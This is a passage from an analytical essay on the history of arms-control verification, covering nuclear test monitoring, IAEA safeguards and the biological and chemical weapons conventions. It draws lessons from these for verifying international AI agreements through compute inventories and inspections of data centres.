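Those data mattered because hot rock beneath the Nevada test site weakens seismic waves more than the cooler rock beneath Kazakhstan. The same explosion therefore looks bigger in Kazakhstan. Richards and Zavales give published formulas for the two sites, where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10:

- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y
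- Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

The second formula gives a magnitude of about 6.08 for a legal 150-kiloton Soviet test. An analyst who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would get a yield of about 467 kilotons, more than three times the limit. Adding distant stations would not remove the error, because they would all record waves that started in the same rock.

American scientists had known about this since the mid-1960s, when an 80-kiloton US test in Alaska looked like 300 kilotons under the Nevada formula. In 1977 an Air Force review panel agreed that estimates of Soviet tests needed a correction, but it recommended only about half the correction the data supported, to avoid underestimating the tests. In the example above, half the correction would still make a legal test look like one of about 265 kilotons.

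From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Officials said that estimates of Soviet yields were accurate only to within a factor of two, so a test that measured 150 kilotons might really be 300. Van Der Vink and Paine calculate that a 300-kiloton test would have had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below. A country that cheated would have been just as likely to have its test measured at over 600. They add that analysts could have cut the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.5 by combining three independent kinds of seismic measurement. This would have reduced random errors, but only data from Soviet tests could have properly corrected the error caused by differences between the test sites.

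Van Der Vink and Paine were campaigning for a complete ban, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group involved in the dispute. But the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) supports much of their case. The committee ruled out any major Soviet violation. It found the test record consistent with either full compliance or a few slight violations, which would have had no clear military purpose.

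The treaty does not seem to have increased research funding. Vela's seismic budget was $10 million in 1974, when the two leaders signed the treaty, and $8 million in 1979. It then rose to $18 million by 1982, after the public accusations began. General growth in military spending may explain some of that rise, but the timing fits the view that a visible dispute does more to increase funding than a quiet, weak regime.

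### The unofficial stations and the joint experiment

The NRDC, a private group, was the first to get American seismographs near the Soviet test site. In May 1986 it agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install three temporary stations around the site in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union had stopped testing the year before and was inviting the United States to do the same, so it had a political reason to show openness. In 1988 a group of American universities followed this precedent and negotiated a longer-lasting network with the Academy.

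The two governments could have started much earlier. In 1979 the United States proposed a station at Obninsk, near Moscow, and the Soviets accepted. The United States then withdrew the offer because of technology export controls that followed the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan. In 1987 members of Congress proposed 12 official stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the plan while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory.

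President Reagan preferred an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the nuclear device. The shock wave from the explosion crushes and shortens the cable. Instruments record how quickly the cable shortens, and analysts calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock. The administration expected the result to be accurate to within about 30% for tests above 50 kilotons in familiar kinds of rock.

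In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear test at its own site. This let both countries compare CORRTEX with seismic readings of the same explosions. At the Nevada test, according to press reports that Van Der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX gave readings of 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently above the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. American officials insisted that the test was within the limit.

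If the true yield was 140 kilotons, CORRTEX was 11 to 16% too high, well within its expected accuracy. One explosion cannot show which method is better, and the American government refused to release the data from the Soviet test. But both sides learned from the experiment that ordinary measurement error could make a legal test look like a violation. It was also a harder trial than today's AI pilots between willing partners, because the two governments were rivals in a dispute about cheating.

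The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for Congress, had already concluded that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than seismic methods calibrated with Soviet data. Calibration was probably the experiment's most valuable result. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported that American experts had checked their seismic methods against on-site measurements, learned more about the geology of the Soviet sites and improved their analysis. These changes lowered their estimates of the yields of past Soviet tests. The committee did not report how much each change contributed, but the joint experiment was the obvious source of the on-site measurements, since the new treaty rules were not yet in force. In its February 1990 annual report, the administration dropped the charge of "likely" violations and said only that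 past evidence had suggested some tests over the limit.

Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed a new verification protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in June 1990. It let each country inspect the other's test sites for any test above 35 kilotons. For tests above 50 kilotons, the inspecting country could also measure the shock wave on site and use seismic stations inside the testing country. The committee judged that hiding a large violation would now take a long, expensive and risky effort. The Senate unanimously approved the treaty in September, 16 years after Nixon signed it.

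The joint experiment was one of several causes of this protocol. Reagan had called for new rules based on CORRTEX before the experiment, and relations between the two countries were improving quickly. The weak treaty also helped, because it gave the governments a specific limit to argue about and a text they could add inspections to. The experiment let them practise a procedure before committing to it, and its measurements helped to settle an old accusation.

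Van Der Vink and Paine think the CORRTEX effort was largely a diversion. CORRTEX requires a host that announces its test and lets the other side drill a hole beside it, so it cannot find secret tests under a complete ban. The Reagan and Bush administrations opposed such a ban and described the threshold treaty as a necessary first step. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some of his colleagues valued CORRTEX because work on it would delay pressure for a complete ban. An AI trial that only works on declared training runs could likewise help governments avoid stronger verification if they funded it instead of research on finding undeclared runs.

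### A network that works before its treaty

During the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit, scientists continued the work most relevant to a complete ban. In 1976, a disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which brought together specialists from many countries to design a system for exchanging seismic data. The group ran large international exercises in 1984 and 1991, before serious negotiations on a complete ban resumed, and began a third in 1995. The exercises let countries practise sending and combining data without first accepting any limit on testing.

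During the 1980s the Pentagon spent a growing share of Vela's research budget on a Center for Seismic Studies, which the National Research Council identifies as the forerunner of the prototype International Data Centre. Parts of the global monitoring network were operating by 1995, a year before governments agreed on the text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

The treaty's seismic network has 170 stations, the same number as one version of the Geneva design. Fifty primary stations send data continuously to the International Data Centre, and 120 auxiliary stations provide more when analysts ask for it. Other stations detect sound waves in the air and the sea or sample the air for radioactive material, bringing the total to about 300.

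Richards and Zavales report that the primary stations can detect and locate events down to a magnitude of about 3.25 in Europe, Asia and North America. Signals at that magnitude are about 30 times smaller than at 4.75, the threshold that the United States proposed in 1960 for a partial ban on underground tests. They also think that the original Geneva network would have performed about ten times better than the standard the United States had set for a complete ban. The governments could not have known this in 1958, but they could have found out by building part of the network.

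Baker finds no known major failure in the current system. The system shows that countries can run a strong monitoring network before the treaty behind it is in force. Much of the technical work was done through research and joint exercises before 1996. The treaty text then set a common design and a list of stations, and its signatories created a commission to build and run the stations.

The treaty has still not entered into force, and in 2023 Baker saw little prospect that it would. Analysts can already use sensors to locate a suspicious event in another country, but inspectors will have the right to visit the site only if the treaty enters into force. Kennedy and Khrushchev failed to agree on a right to inspect in 1963, and that right still depends on a binding agreement.

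## Nuclear safeguards before and after Iraq

Seismologists could study Soviet nuclear tests from other continents, but inspectors have to visit nuclear material to check that it stays in peaceful use. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 partly for this purpose. Its checks, known as safeguards, are the closest precedent for an AI regime that starts with declared sites, because they started the same way. For about two decades, the IAEA left secret sites largely to national intelligence agencies, and Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while inspectors were visiting its declared facilities.

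### From single deliveries to whole countries

In 1946, before the agency existed, a board of consultants warned the US government that inspections would not be enough if governments were otherwise free to exploit atomic energy, as Mayhew and colleagues recount. A UN commission then debated where inspectors could go and what they could measure. The commission stopped its work in 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power.

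The first safeguards were much narrower than the ones the commission had debated. The Nuclear Threat Initiative traces them to deals in the 1950s in which one country supplied another with nuclear material or technology and wanted to know that it stayed in peaceful use. The IAEA issued its first standard rules in 1961 and extended them several times that decade. Agreements under these rules covered only the items they listed. Inspectors could conclude that a particular reactor and its fuel were not serving a weapons programme, but the country could run an uninspected plant next door without breaking the agreement.

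The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, widened the obligation by requiring every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The IAEA published a standard text for these "comprehensive" agreements in 1972. The treaty gave countries 18 months from the start of negotiations to bring an agreement into force. In *IAEA Safeguards*, Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues (2019) counted 11 countries that still had not done so, some after almost half a century.

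Under a comprehensive agreement, a government lists its facilities that hold nuclear material, apart from uranium mines, mills and some waste sites. It keeps accounts of what enters and leaves each one, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. Inspectors measure many containers quickly to detect whether a state has taken a lot of material from a few of them, and measure a random sample more precisely to detect whether it has taken a little from each of many. They use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits.

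Inspectors return every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95% chance of detecting the diversion of enough material for one bomb, which it puts at 8 kilograms for plutonium. Critics think a bomb might need only an eighth to a half as much material as the agency assumes. Even so, the checks at declared facilities are strong. Baker finds no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under a comprehensive agreement.

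| Agreement | What inspectors can see | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Facility-specific, from 1961 | The items on the agreement's list | The listed items stayed in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive, from 1972 | Declared nuclear material and the facilities that hold it | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive with an Additional Protocol, from 1997 | Also mines, research, equipment factories and closed plants, and any other location under certain conditions | All nuclear material in the country stayed in peaceful use, if the agency can rule out undeclared activity |

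### Correct and complete declarations

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Suppose a government declares 50 kilograms of uranium at one site and inspectors find exactly 50. The declaration is correct, but it is incomplete if the government has another 20 kilograms in a building it did not list, and better scales would not help the inspectors find them.

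Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly checked its declared material. After a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991, it emerged that Iraq had also been running a secret weapons programme in buildings next to the facilities the inspectors visited. More visits to the declared facilities would not have revealed it, just as repeated chip counts at declared data centres would not reveal an undeclared data centre.

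Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the NPT. Safeguards under comprehensive agreements detected North Korea's efforts but missed those of Iran, Iraq, Libya, Syria, South Korea and Yugoslavia. None of the seven acquired a nuclear weapon while still a member, but safeguards were not the only reason. Iraq lost a war, and Israel bombed a Syrian facility that the agency concluded several years later had "very likely" been a reactor.

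### What governments knew before 1991

Specialists knew that inspectors were hardly looking for secret plants. Besides the hope that intelligence agencies would find them, Baker lists three reasons experts give for this gap: most countries seemed unable to build a complete secret fuel supply, governments would not accept inspectors going wherever they liked, and the IAEA had no good method of searching. Baker warns that the experts offer little evidence for these explanations. But an IAEA history confirms the one about government resistance, reporting that governments would once have regarded even short-notice inspections as an inadmissible breach of sovereignty.

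The legal position was less clear. Baker describes comprehensive agreements as intended only to verify material at known facilities. Rockwood and colleagues hold that the agency already has both the right and the obligation to check whether declarations are complete. The NPT's wording favours their view, since it refers to all nuclear material and not just declared material. Mayhew and colleagues write that the system concentrated on declared facilities "as a practical matter". Laura Rockwood, who contributed to both studies, was the main author of the Additional Protocol and a senior legal adviser at the IAEA, so she has an interest in a broad reading of the agency's powers. But if she is right, governments and the agency had come to accept narrower checks than their agreements required.

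The inspectors' findings about Iraq's declared material may well have been accurate. The false assurance came from the combination of inspections and intelligence. Governments knew the inspections had a gap but were too confident that intelligence agencies would fill it.

Their reaction in 1991 supports this reading, because governments that had fully allowed for the risk would have had less reason to demand new rules. But some of the reaction may have been ordinary learning, since before Iraq no NPT member state was known to have got very far with a secret programme. Baker still thinks negotiators could have acted earlier, because nuclear technology was spreading and countries had become used to inspections.

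### From environmental samples to the Additional Protocol

The IAEA first concluded that its existing agreements allowed it to demand design information about new facilities earlier and to take environmental samples, and it started doing both. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory checks the cloth for particles of nuclear material that the declared work cannot explain. Inspectors can therefore find evidence of past work in a building even if it no longer holds enough nuclear material to weigh.

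Other changes needed new legal authority. A reform effort known as Programme 93+2 produced the Model Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in May 1997, six years after the discovery in Iraq. A state that adopts it must also declare:

- other buildings on the same site as a nuclear facility
- uranium mines and mills
- nuclear research that uses no nuclear material
- factories that make equipment such as centrifuges, which enrich uranium
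- closed nuclear facilities

The first item would have covered buildings like the ones Iraq used. A cheating government could still leave them off the list, but they would then be harder to explain if inspectors learned about them, because governments rarely have a peaceful reason to hide a nuclear site.

The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access", meaning visits beyond the routine checks of declared material. They can generally enter the additional declared places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to go anywhere else in the country, but they must take environmental samples there first, and can look around or use other instruments only if the samples do not resolve the question. A government that cannot let them in must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them at a neighbouring location or by other means.

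These conditions were a compromise. Early drafts by the agency's staff would have allowed sampling almost anywhere and for any purpose, and governments worried that this would be intrusive and might conflict with their constitutions. Some countries also feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The nuclear powers eased this concern by volunteering to accept safeguards at their own commercial plants.

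Even with the protocol, the IAEA has no comprehensive way to find secret sites by itself. Baker concludes that the agency still relies mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies. But inspectors can now act on a tip, and their samples are more credible to other governments than an accusation from one country's spies.

### North Korea and South Africa

In the early 1990s, before the protocol existed, cases in two other countries tested how well the IAEA could check that declarations were complete. After North Korea's comprehensive agreement came into force, the first inspections showed that it had processed more plutonium than it claimed. The agency also concluded that North Korea was probably hiding facilities. Accounting for declared material exposed undeclared activity because the two were physically connected through the plutonium.

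The finding shows what a weak regime can achieve when its staff look for inconsistencies, although Baker gives part of the credit to information from other governments. Inspectors gave other governments several years' warning, but North Korea refused to cooperate and diplomacy failed to bring it into compliance. The country later announced that it was leaving the NPT and built nuclear weapons.

South Africa revealed that it had dismantled a secret weapons programme and, wanting to be believed, gave inspectors access "any time, anywhere". Mayhew and colleagues report that the IAEA reconstructed the country's past nuclear activities and verified that it had ended all its weapons-related work. The verification was low-tech, and inspectors had almost unlimited access. The agency learned what evidence of completeness looks like, but not how to obtain it from a government that resists.

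NTI presents the three countries together as the reason the agency needed new tools. Baker thinks Iraq mattered most, since discussions of the Additional Protocol often leave out the other two. He quotes Rafael Grossi, who later headed the IAEA, comparing Iraq's effect on safeguards to Chernobyl's effect on nuclear safety.

### Would reform have come without Iraq?

The existing regime made the response to Iraq much faster. The IAEA already had inspectors, laboratories and a board that could approve a new text, and governments had been subject to inspections for decades. The protocol supplements the comprehensive agreements, so governments did not have to renegotiate the rules for declared facilities. A research programme could have offered governments better instruments in 1991, but it could not have given inspectors the right to enter a building.

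The declared-material model lasted from the early 1970s to the early 1990s, and its failure was exposed by a war fought for other reasons rather than by the safeguards regime itself. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, it might have finished a bomb before anyone changed the rules. The 20 years of experience helped build the inspectorate that carried out the reform, but they do not seem to have created much pressure for it.

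Later reforms had mixed results. In 2005 the IAEA's board tightened a protocol that suspends many routine checks in countries with little or no nuclear material, which Rockwood and colleagues count as a success. That year the board also set up a committee to consider stronger safeguards, but its two-year mandate ran out before members agreed on even the most modest proposals.

In the mid-2010s, the agency's staff tried to extend the idea of planning inspections around a whole country instead of each facility separately. If analysts believe that a country cannot extract plutonium from spent fuel, for example, inspectors can spend less time on its nuclear waste and more on its enrichment plants. Some member states objected, and even challenged measures in place since the early 1990s. Reforms that governments have accepted can therefore be contested again once the memory of the failure that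 prompted them fades.

Governments wanted broader assurance from nuclear safeguards but did not reliably pay for it, so the history gives little support to the claim that a verification regime attracts enough money. Baker puts the IAEA's verification budget at about $150 million in 2022. More than two decades after the Additional Protocol, Rockwood and colleagues list chronic underfunding among the agency's problems.

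### Countries without an Additional Protocol

Most governments don't regard adopting the Additional Protocol as an NPT obligation. The European Union considers a comprehensive agreement together with an Additional Protocol the "current verification standard", according to a June 2026 statement from its diplomatic service, the EEAS. But a country can decline the protocol and remain an NPT member in good standing.

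*IAEA6月理事会*, a June 2026 statement to the IAEA's board by the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, puts the number of states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force at 140. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counts 188 states without nuclear weapons. By these figures, about 48 of them, roughly a quarter, lack an Additional Protocol in force, though most of the 48 have a comprehensive agreement. The IAEA's figures give a slightly lower total because the agency counts a different group of states.

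Progress has become slow. In March 2019, 128 states had both agreements. By June 2025, the total was 138, according to the IAEA, and Guinea and Somalia have joined since. At the average rate since 2019, the remaining states would take almost 30 years to join, and they may include the most reluctant ones.

Many of the countries outside the protocol have hardly any nuclear activity, and some are too poor or troubled by conflict to make joining a priority. But the agency's 2018 priority list for new protocols included Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Syria and Venezuela. Because the protocol was voluntary, it did not cover Syria, which had very likely built a secret reactor and was one of the countries where inspectors needed it most.

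Nuclear exporters debated for about ten years whether to make the protocol a condition of trade. In 2011 they settled for requiring it only for the most sensitive technology, which is used to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Even for that technology, they allowed an approved regional arrangement as a substitute until the buyer adopts the protocol.

Adopting the protocol does not immediately produce a stronger conclusion either. For 2024 the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states that then had both agreements. For 61 others it could conclude this only about declared material. That group has barely changed in size, from 62 states in 2019 and 60 in 2021. The agency does at least publish a weaker conclusion where it lacks the evidence for a stronger one, which reduces the risk of false assurance.

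Governments can also withdraw access. Iran began applying the protocol provisionally in January 2016 as part of the nuclear deal and stopped in February 2021, after the United States had left the deal, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024*. While the protocol applied, environmental samples from three sites contained uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that attacks and continuing threats had made even normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", as the IAEA (2026) reported to its board.

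### Which lessons apply to AI

Some of this experience depends on uranium and plutonium, and some would apply to any regime that starts from declarations. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 tools the agency uses to evaluate countries and looked for an AI counterpart to each. She rated how feasible each counterpart would be to adopt, based on technical difficulty, the institutions required, political willingness and the time needed, but did not rate how likely it would be to catch cheating.

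Her most useful general point is about comparing sources. The IAEA uses government declarations, inspectors' findings, and other information such as news, scientific papers and tips. In Iraq, the inspectors' findings could agree with the declarations because both concerned the same declared facilities. This lesson does not depend on radioactivity, so an AI verifier would also need evidence from outside the declared sites, such as shipping records.

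Krawec gives her highest rating to an open-source database. The IAEA's version searches automatically for relevant news, government documents, social media posts and research, and updates twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility, and analysts correct the tags. An AI version could cover model releases, patents and hardware shipments. Researchers could build it without permission from governments or companies, so it is a sensible early step. But intelligence agencies with far better sources failed to expose Iraq's programme, and a public database would miss more than they do.

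She gives voluntary reporting a medium rating. Some governments tell the IAEA about exports of uranium ore concentrate that they aren't required to report, or send information monthly instead of yearly. AI companies could similarly publish summaries of their compute use and the results of attempts to make their models misbehave. Such reports would help mainly where someone else could check them.

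A compulsory hardware inventory would require companies to submit a confidential list of the chips, memory and networking equipment in each data centre. It gets a low rating because no international body has the power to demand such a list. Krawec is right that this makes it a poor choice for next year, but the Iraqi case suggests that a weak regime needs to acquire legal power more than anything else. A verification programme that used only the easiest tools could raise suspicions about an unlisted building but have no way to resolve them.

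Inventories would also work less well for AI than for nuclear material. A weapon needs a minimum quantity of plutonium or enriched uranium, and material removed from one inventory must be somewhere else. Each chip is also in only one place, but an operator could copy a trained model to another building and leave the original where inspectors last saw it.

Environmental sampling has no good AI counterpart, because a finished training run leaves no particles for inspectors to collect. The best evidence of it may be in logs and files, which the operator can delete or falsify unless a secure device has recorded them elsewhere. Inspectors who gained access late would therefore learn less at a suspicious data centre than at a suspicious nuclear site, so an AI regime would need to preserve records from the beginning.

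How often inspectors need to visit also depends on the technology. Critics already consider some of the IAEA's inspection intervals out of date because modern plants enrich uranium faster. Inspectors of AI would have to revise their intervals more often.

The legal lesson carries over best to AI. The IAEA could start sampling soon after 1991 because its agreements already permitted it, while broader access took six more years to draft and still depends on each country's consent. If a first AI agreement covers only chip counts at listed sites, inspectors will have no authority to investigate when someone finds an unlisted one. Negotiators could instead include a right to investigate undeclared sites and expect inspectors to use it rarely. This could be the hardest clause to agree on, because the United States and China would each have to accept that inspectors might visit a building it wanted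 to keep private if the other became suspicious.

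## The Biological Weapons Convention and comparisons across treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975 and now has 189 parties. Its checks are still so weak that many people would not call them verification. Governments could strengthen nuclear inspections after Iraq's secret nuclear programme was discovered because they already had an inspectorate, but the BWC has never had one.

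A government that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, which may then investigate. Each of the council's five permanent members can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union had this veto while it was secretly breaking the treaty.

### A violation nobody could resolve

The Soviet government expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it joined the convention. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that outwardly made medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect the site. Western governments began to grasp the scale of the programme only when one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. President Yeltsin of Russia admitted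 in 1992 that the programme had existed.

American officials suspected a violation for years but had no way to confirm it or rule it out. No inspectors were reporting compliance, so this was not a case of a weak check giving false assurance.

In the early 1990s, biological arms control had a shock comparable to the one Iraq gave nuclear safeguards, but no agency was in place to use it to strengthen verification. Russia, Britain and the United States instead made an ad hoc agreement in 1992 to visit some of one another's sites. Russia never opened its military laboratories, and the visits petered out within a few years. The convention is therefore a warning about starting with almost no checks, but it is weaker evidence about a regime that starts with real though limited inspections, as early nuclear safeguards did.

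### Four decades of voluntary declarations

In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange information every year to reduce suspicion. Their declarations, called "confidence-building measures", cover laboratories, defence research, disease outbreaks, vaccine plants and similar subjects. Governments write the declarations themselves and face no legal penalty for failing to submit them.

Shearer, Potter and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University report in *BWC Confidence-Building Measures* that participation in the measures first exceeded half of the parties in 2021. They also describe doubts about whether the declarations are complete and accurate, and a lack of analysis of their contents. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), the record stood at 113 declarations in September 2025,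 or 60% of the parties.

Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* notes that governments restricted public access to 74 of those 113 declarations. Independent researchers could therefore read 39, covering about a fifth of the parties.

The declarations have built very little capacity. The parties created the support unit in 2006, three decades after the treaty took effect, and in 2022 they agreed to raise its staff from three to four. The unit collects the declarations, runs an online archive and services meetings. It doesn't check whether declarations are true, so its staff get no practice at detecting false ones.

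Some governments want to go further with voluntary steps, such as inviting foreign experts to visit a laboratory. CBW Events (2025), a daily newsletter from the talks, describes a long-standing split over these offers. Some parties think voluntary steps distract from formal verification, while others see them as a way to test ideas that formal verification might later use. The parties have not settled this disagreement, which is the same as the one over first steps in AI.

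### The protocol that failed in 2001

The parties tried to add verification, and in 1991 they set up a group of government experts, VEREX, to study whether it was technically possible. The experts assessed 21 measures, including monitoring scientific publications, interviewing staff, taking samples and keeping instruments permanently on site. In their 1993 report, they concluded that no single measure could reliably distinguish forbidden work from permitted work, but that combinations could strengthen the treaty.

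Negotiators then spent six years on a legally binding protocol. The 2001 draft would have required states to declare their most relevant facilities, sent inspectors to a random selection of them, allowed investigations of suspected violations and created an organisation to carry out these measures. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its officials argued that the protocol would not improve their ability to verify compliance and would put biodefence work and company secrets at risk. In December they proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the talks collapsed.

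The American argument was partly against weak verification. A random visit to a declared vaccine plant would probably not have exposed a programme like the Soviet one, which was concealed by plausible civilian work and military fences. Supporters could answer that the protocol would have given a new organisation the right to investigate, which nobody had after Sverdlovsk. The protocol never took effect, so nobody knows which side was right about how it would have developed.

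### The talks since 2022

Verification did not return to the formal agenda until 2022, when the parties created a working group to strengthen the convention. The group works by consensus, so any government can block its decisions. It failed to adopt a final report in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025).

By the end of its August 2026 session, the group had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of its draft text, with only five working days left, in December (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, said he was still optimistic but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

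The percentage is less encouraging than it looks, because delegations' agreement to each paragraph lapses if they don't later accept the whole document. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that Iran and Russia were the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, and that the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a deep dispute over export controls between states that want easier access to biological technology and states that insist on their right to refuse it.

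Even if the talks succeeded completely, they would not produce inspectors. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, the drafts recommend another working group, on compliance and verification. In August, delegates were still negotiating which subjects it might discuss.

In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review argues that such a system could help by comparing declarations with procurement notices, patents and scientific papers, and suggests a one-year voluntary pilot. But a system limited to public declarations would scrutinize the most open governments most closely and those that publish nothing least. It could produce reasons to request a visit, but the treaty would still give nobody the right to make one.

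### Technology, secrecy or politics?

Lock-in through the consensus rule can explain at most part of this, because negotiators came close to a protocol in 2001 and a new decision in Washington ended the attempt.

Another explanation is that biology is unusually hard to inspect. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* offers a general theory of why arms control is harder for some technologies, based on two properties. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. When the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors need more access. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is used widely, an inspector who comes to check one thing will see many others, so access is riskier for the host.

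| | Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Military and civilian uses hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Fewest obstacles, as with long-range missiles after 1970 | Intrusive inspections needed but tolerable, as with nuclear technology |
| **Many uses** | Satellites or limited inspections can be enough, as with warships | A "dead zone" in which inspectors need more access than hosts will give, as with cyber weapons |

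Vaynman and Volpe place biological weapons since 1953 in the dead zone. According to War on the Rocks, a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological agent. The plant around it may also hold many commercial secrets unrelated to weapons.

The theory has a problem with chemical weapons, however. Vaynman and Volpe rate them the same as biological weapons, as hard to distinguish, little integrated into armed forces and highly integrated into civilian industry. Yet they put chemical weapons in the category where intrusive inspections are possible. That matches what happened, but the ratings alone would not have predicted it. Vaynman and Volpe also rated how well each case fits their own theory, and found strong support in 23 of 29 cases and none that contradicted it. Biology was the only case they rated as moderate support.

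### Chemical weapons and the choice to wait

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, provided for strong inspections from the start. Members had to declare their chemical weapons and the plants that made them, and inspectors watched the destruction of the declared stockpiles, which finished in 2023. Inspectors also make routine visits to ordinary chemical plants. A member can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, and that member has no right to refuse.

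Both treaties grew out of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but provided no verification. Diplomats discussed the two kinds of weapon together until the late 1960s, when Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately because talks on a chemical ban had stalled, partly over inspections. Governments then accepted a biological ban with hardly any checks and kept negotiating on chemical weapons for another two decades.

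The biological and chemical weapons bans are as close as arms control comes to a comparison between taking a weak agreement now and holding out for a strong one. Holding out for a stronger chemical ban led to inspections, but it also left chemical arsenals legal until the 1990s, and Iraq used its own against Iran and Iraqi Kurds in the 1980s. The biological ban came sooner and may have discouraged many countries from starting a programme. CBW Events credits it with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. However, the largest known biological weapons programme expanded while the ban was in force.

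The comparison is imperfect because the weapons differ in ways that the two ratings leave out. A chemical arsenal usually requires tonnes of agent made from known ingredients, so negotiators could list the chemicals and set thresholds by weight. But a laboratory can grow a dangerous stock of bacteria from a tiny sample and clean its equipment quickly. Chemical manufacturers also helped design the inspections and hosted trial runs, whereas drug companies opposed routine visits under the biological protocol because they feared exposing their production secrets. Politics also favoured the chemical treaty, since the two superpowers were ready to destroy their large stockpiles.

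My reading of these explanations would be worthless if it picked one, so it is better to say what each accounts for.

 

Inspectors of biology would need extensive access because of the nature of the technology, and those with commercial secrets to protect fought hardest against granting it. Politics explains why the collapse came in 2001. The convention's weak start made matters worse because it left no institution with the staff, legal powers or reputation to keep pressing for change.

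The chemical treaty also shows the limits of starting with strong verification powers. No member has ever demanded a challenge inspection, even though investigators concluded that Syrian forces kept using chemical weapons after Syria joined in 2013. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) observes that governments don't request these inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator. It proposes that an AI treaty trigger inspections automatically when monitors detect unusual computing activity, so that no government has to make the accusation.

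AI compute falls between missiles and biology, according to War on the Rocks, because data centres are easy to see but can serve both civilian and military users. An AI agreement's place in Vaynman and Volpe's table therefore depends on what it limits. A limit on the number of large data centres would resemble a limit on warships, but a limit on what the chips compute would be much nearer the dead zone, unless engineers can build devices that reveal only whether the rule was kept. Such devices have not been proven to hold up against a hostile state, according to War on the Rocks.

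### Scoring verification across treaties

Comparing only two treaties can mislead, so researchers have looked for patterns across many. Wan and colleagues built their 100-point score of verification intensity at the Alva Myrdal Centre's two-day research sprint in April 2026. They gave the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, and somewhat less to automatic inspections and how much of a weapon's life cycle the checks cover. They gave the least weight to inspector independence and provisions for satellites.

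| Agreement | Subject | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | Long-range nuclear arms | 58.69 |
| New START | Long-range nuclear arms | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | Intermediate-range missiles | 53.74 |
| 2015 Iran deal | Iran's nuclear programme | 48.82 |
| Open Skies | Observation flights over members' territory | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | Military activity in Antarctica | 17.35 |
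| Seabed Treaty | Nuclear weapons on the sea floor | 13.82 |

Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored 13.97 points higher on average, so danger seems to matter, but there are large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scores near the bottom, although biological weapons could kill enormous numbers of people. Open Skies limits no weapons, yet it scores above the average for the high-risk group because its flights give real access and a host country cannot easily refuse them.

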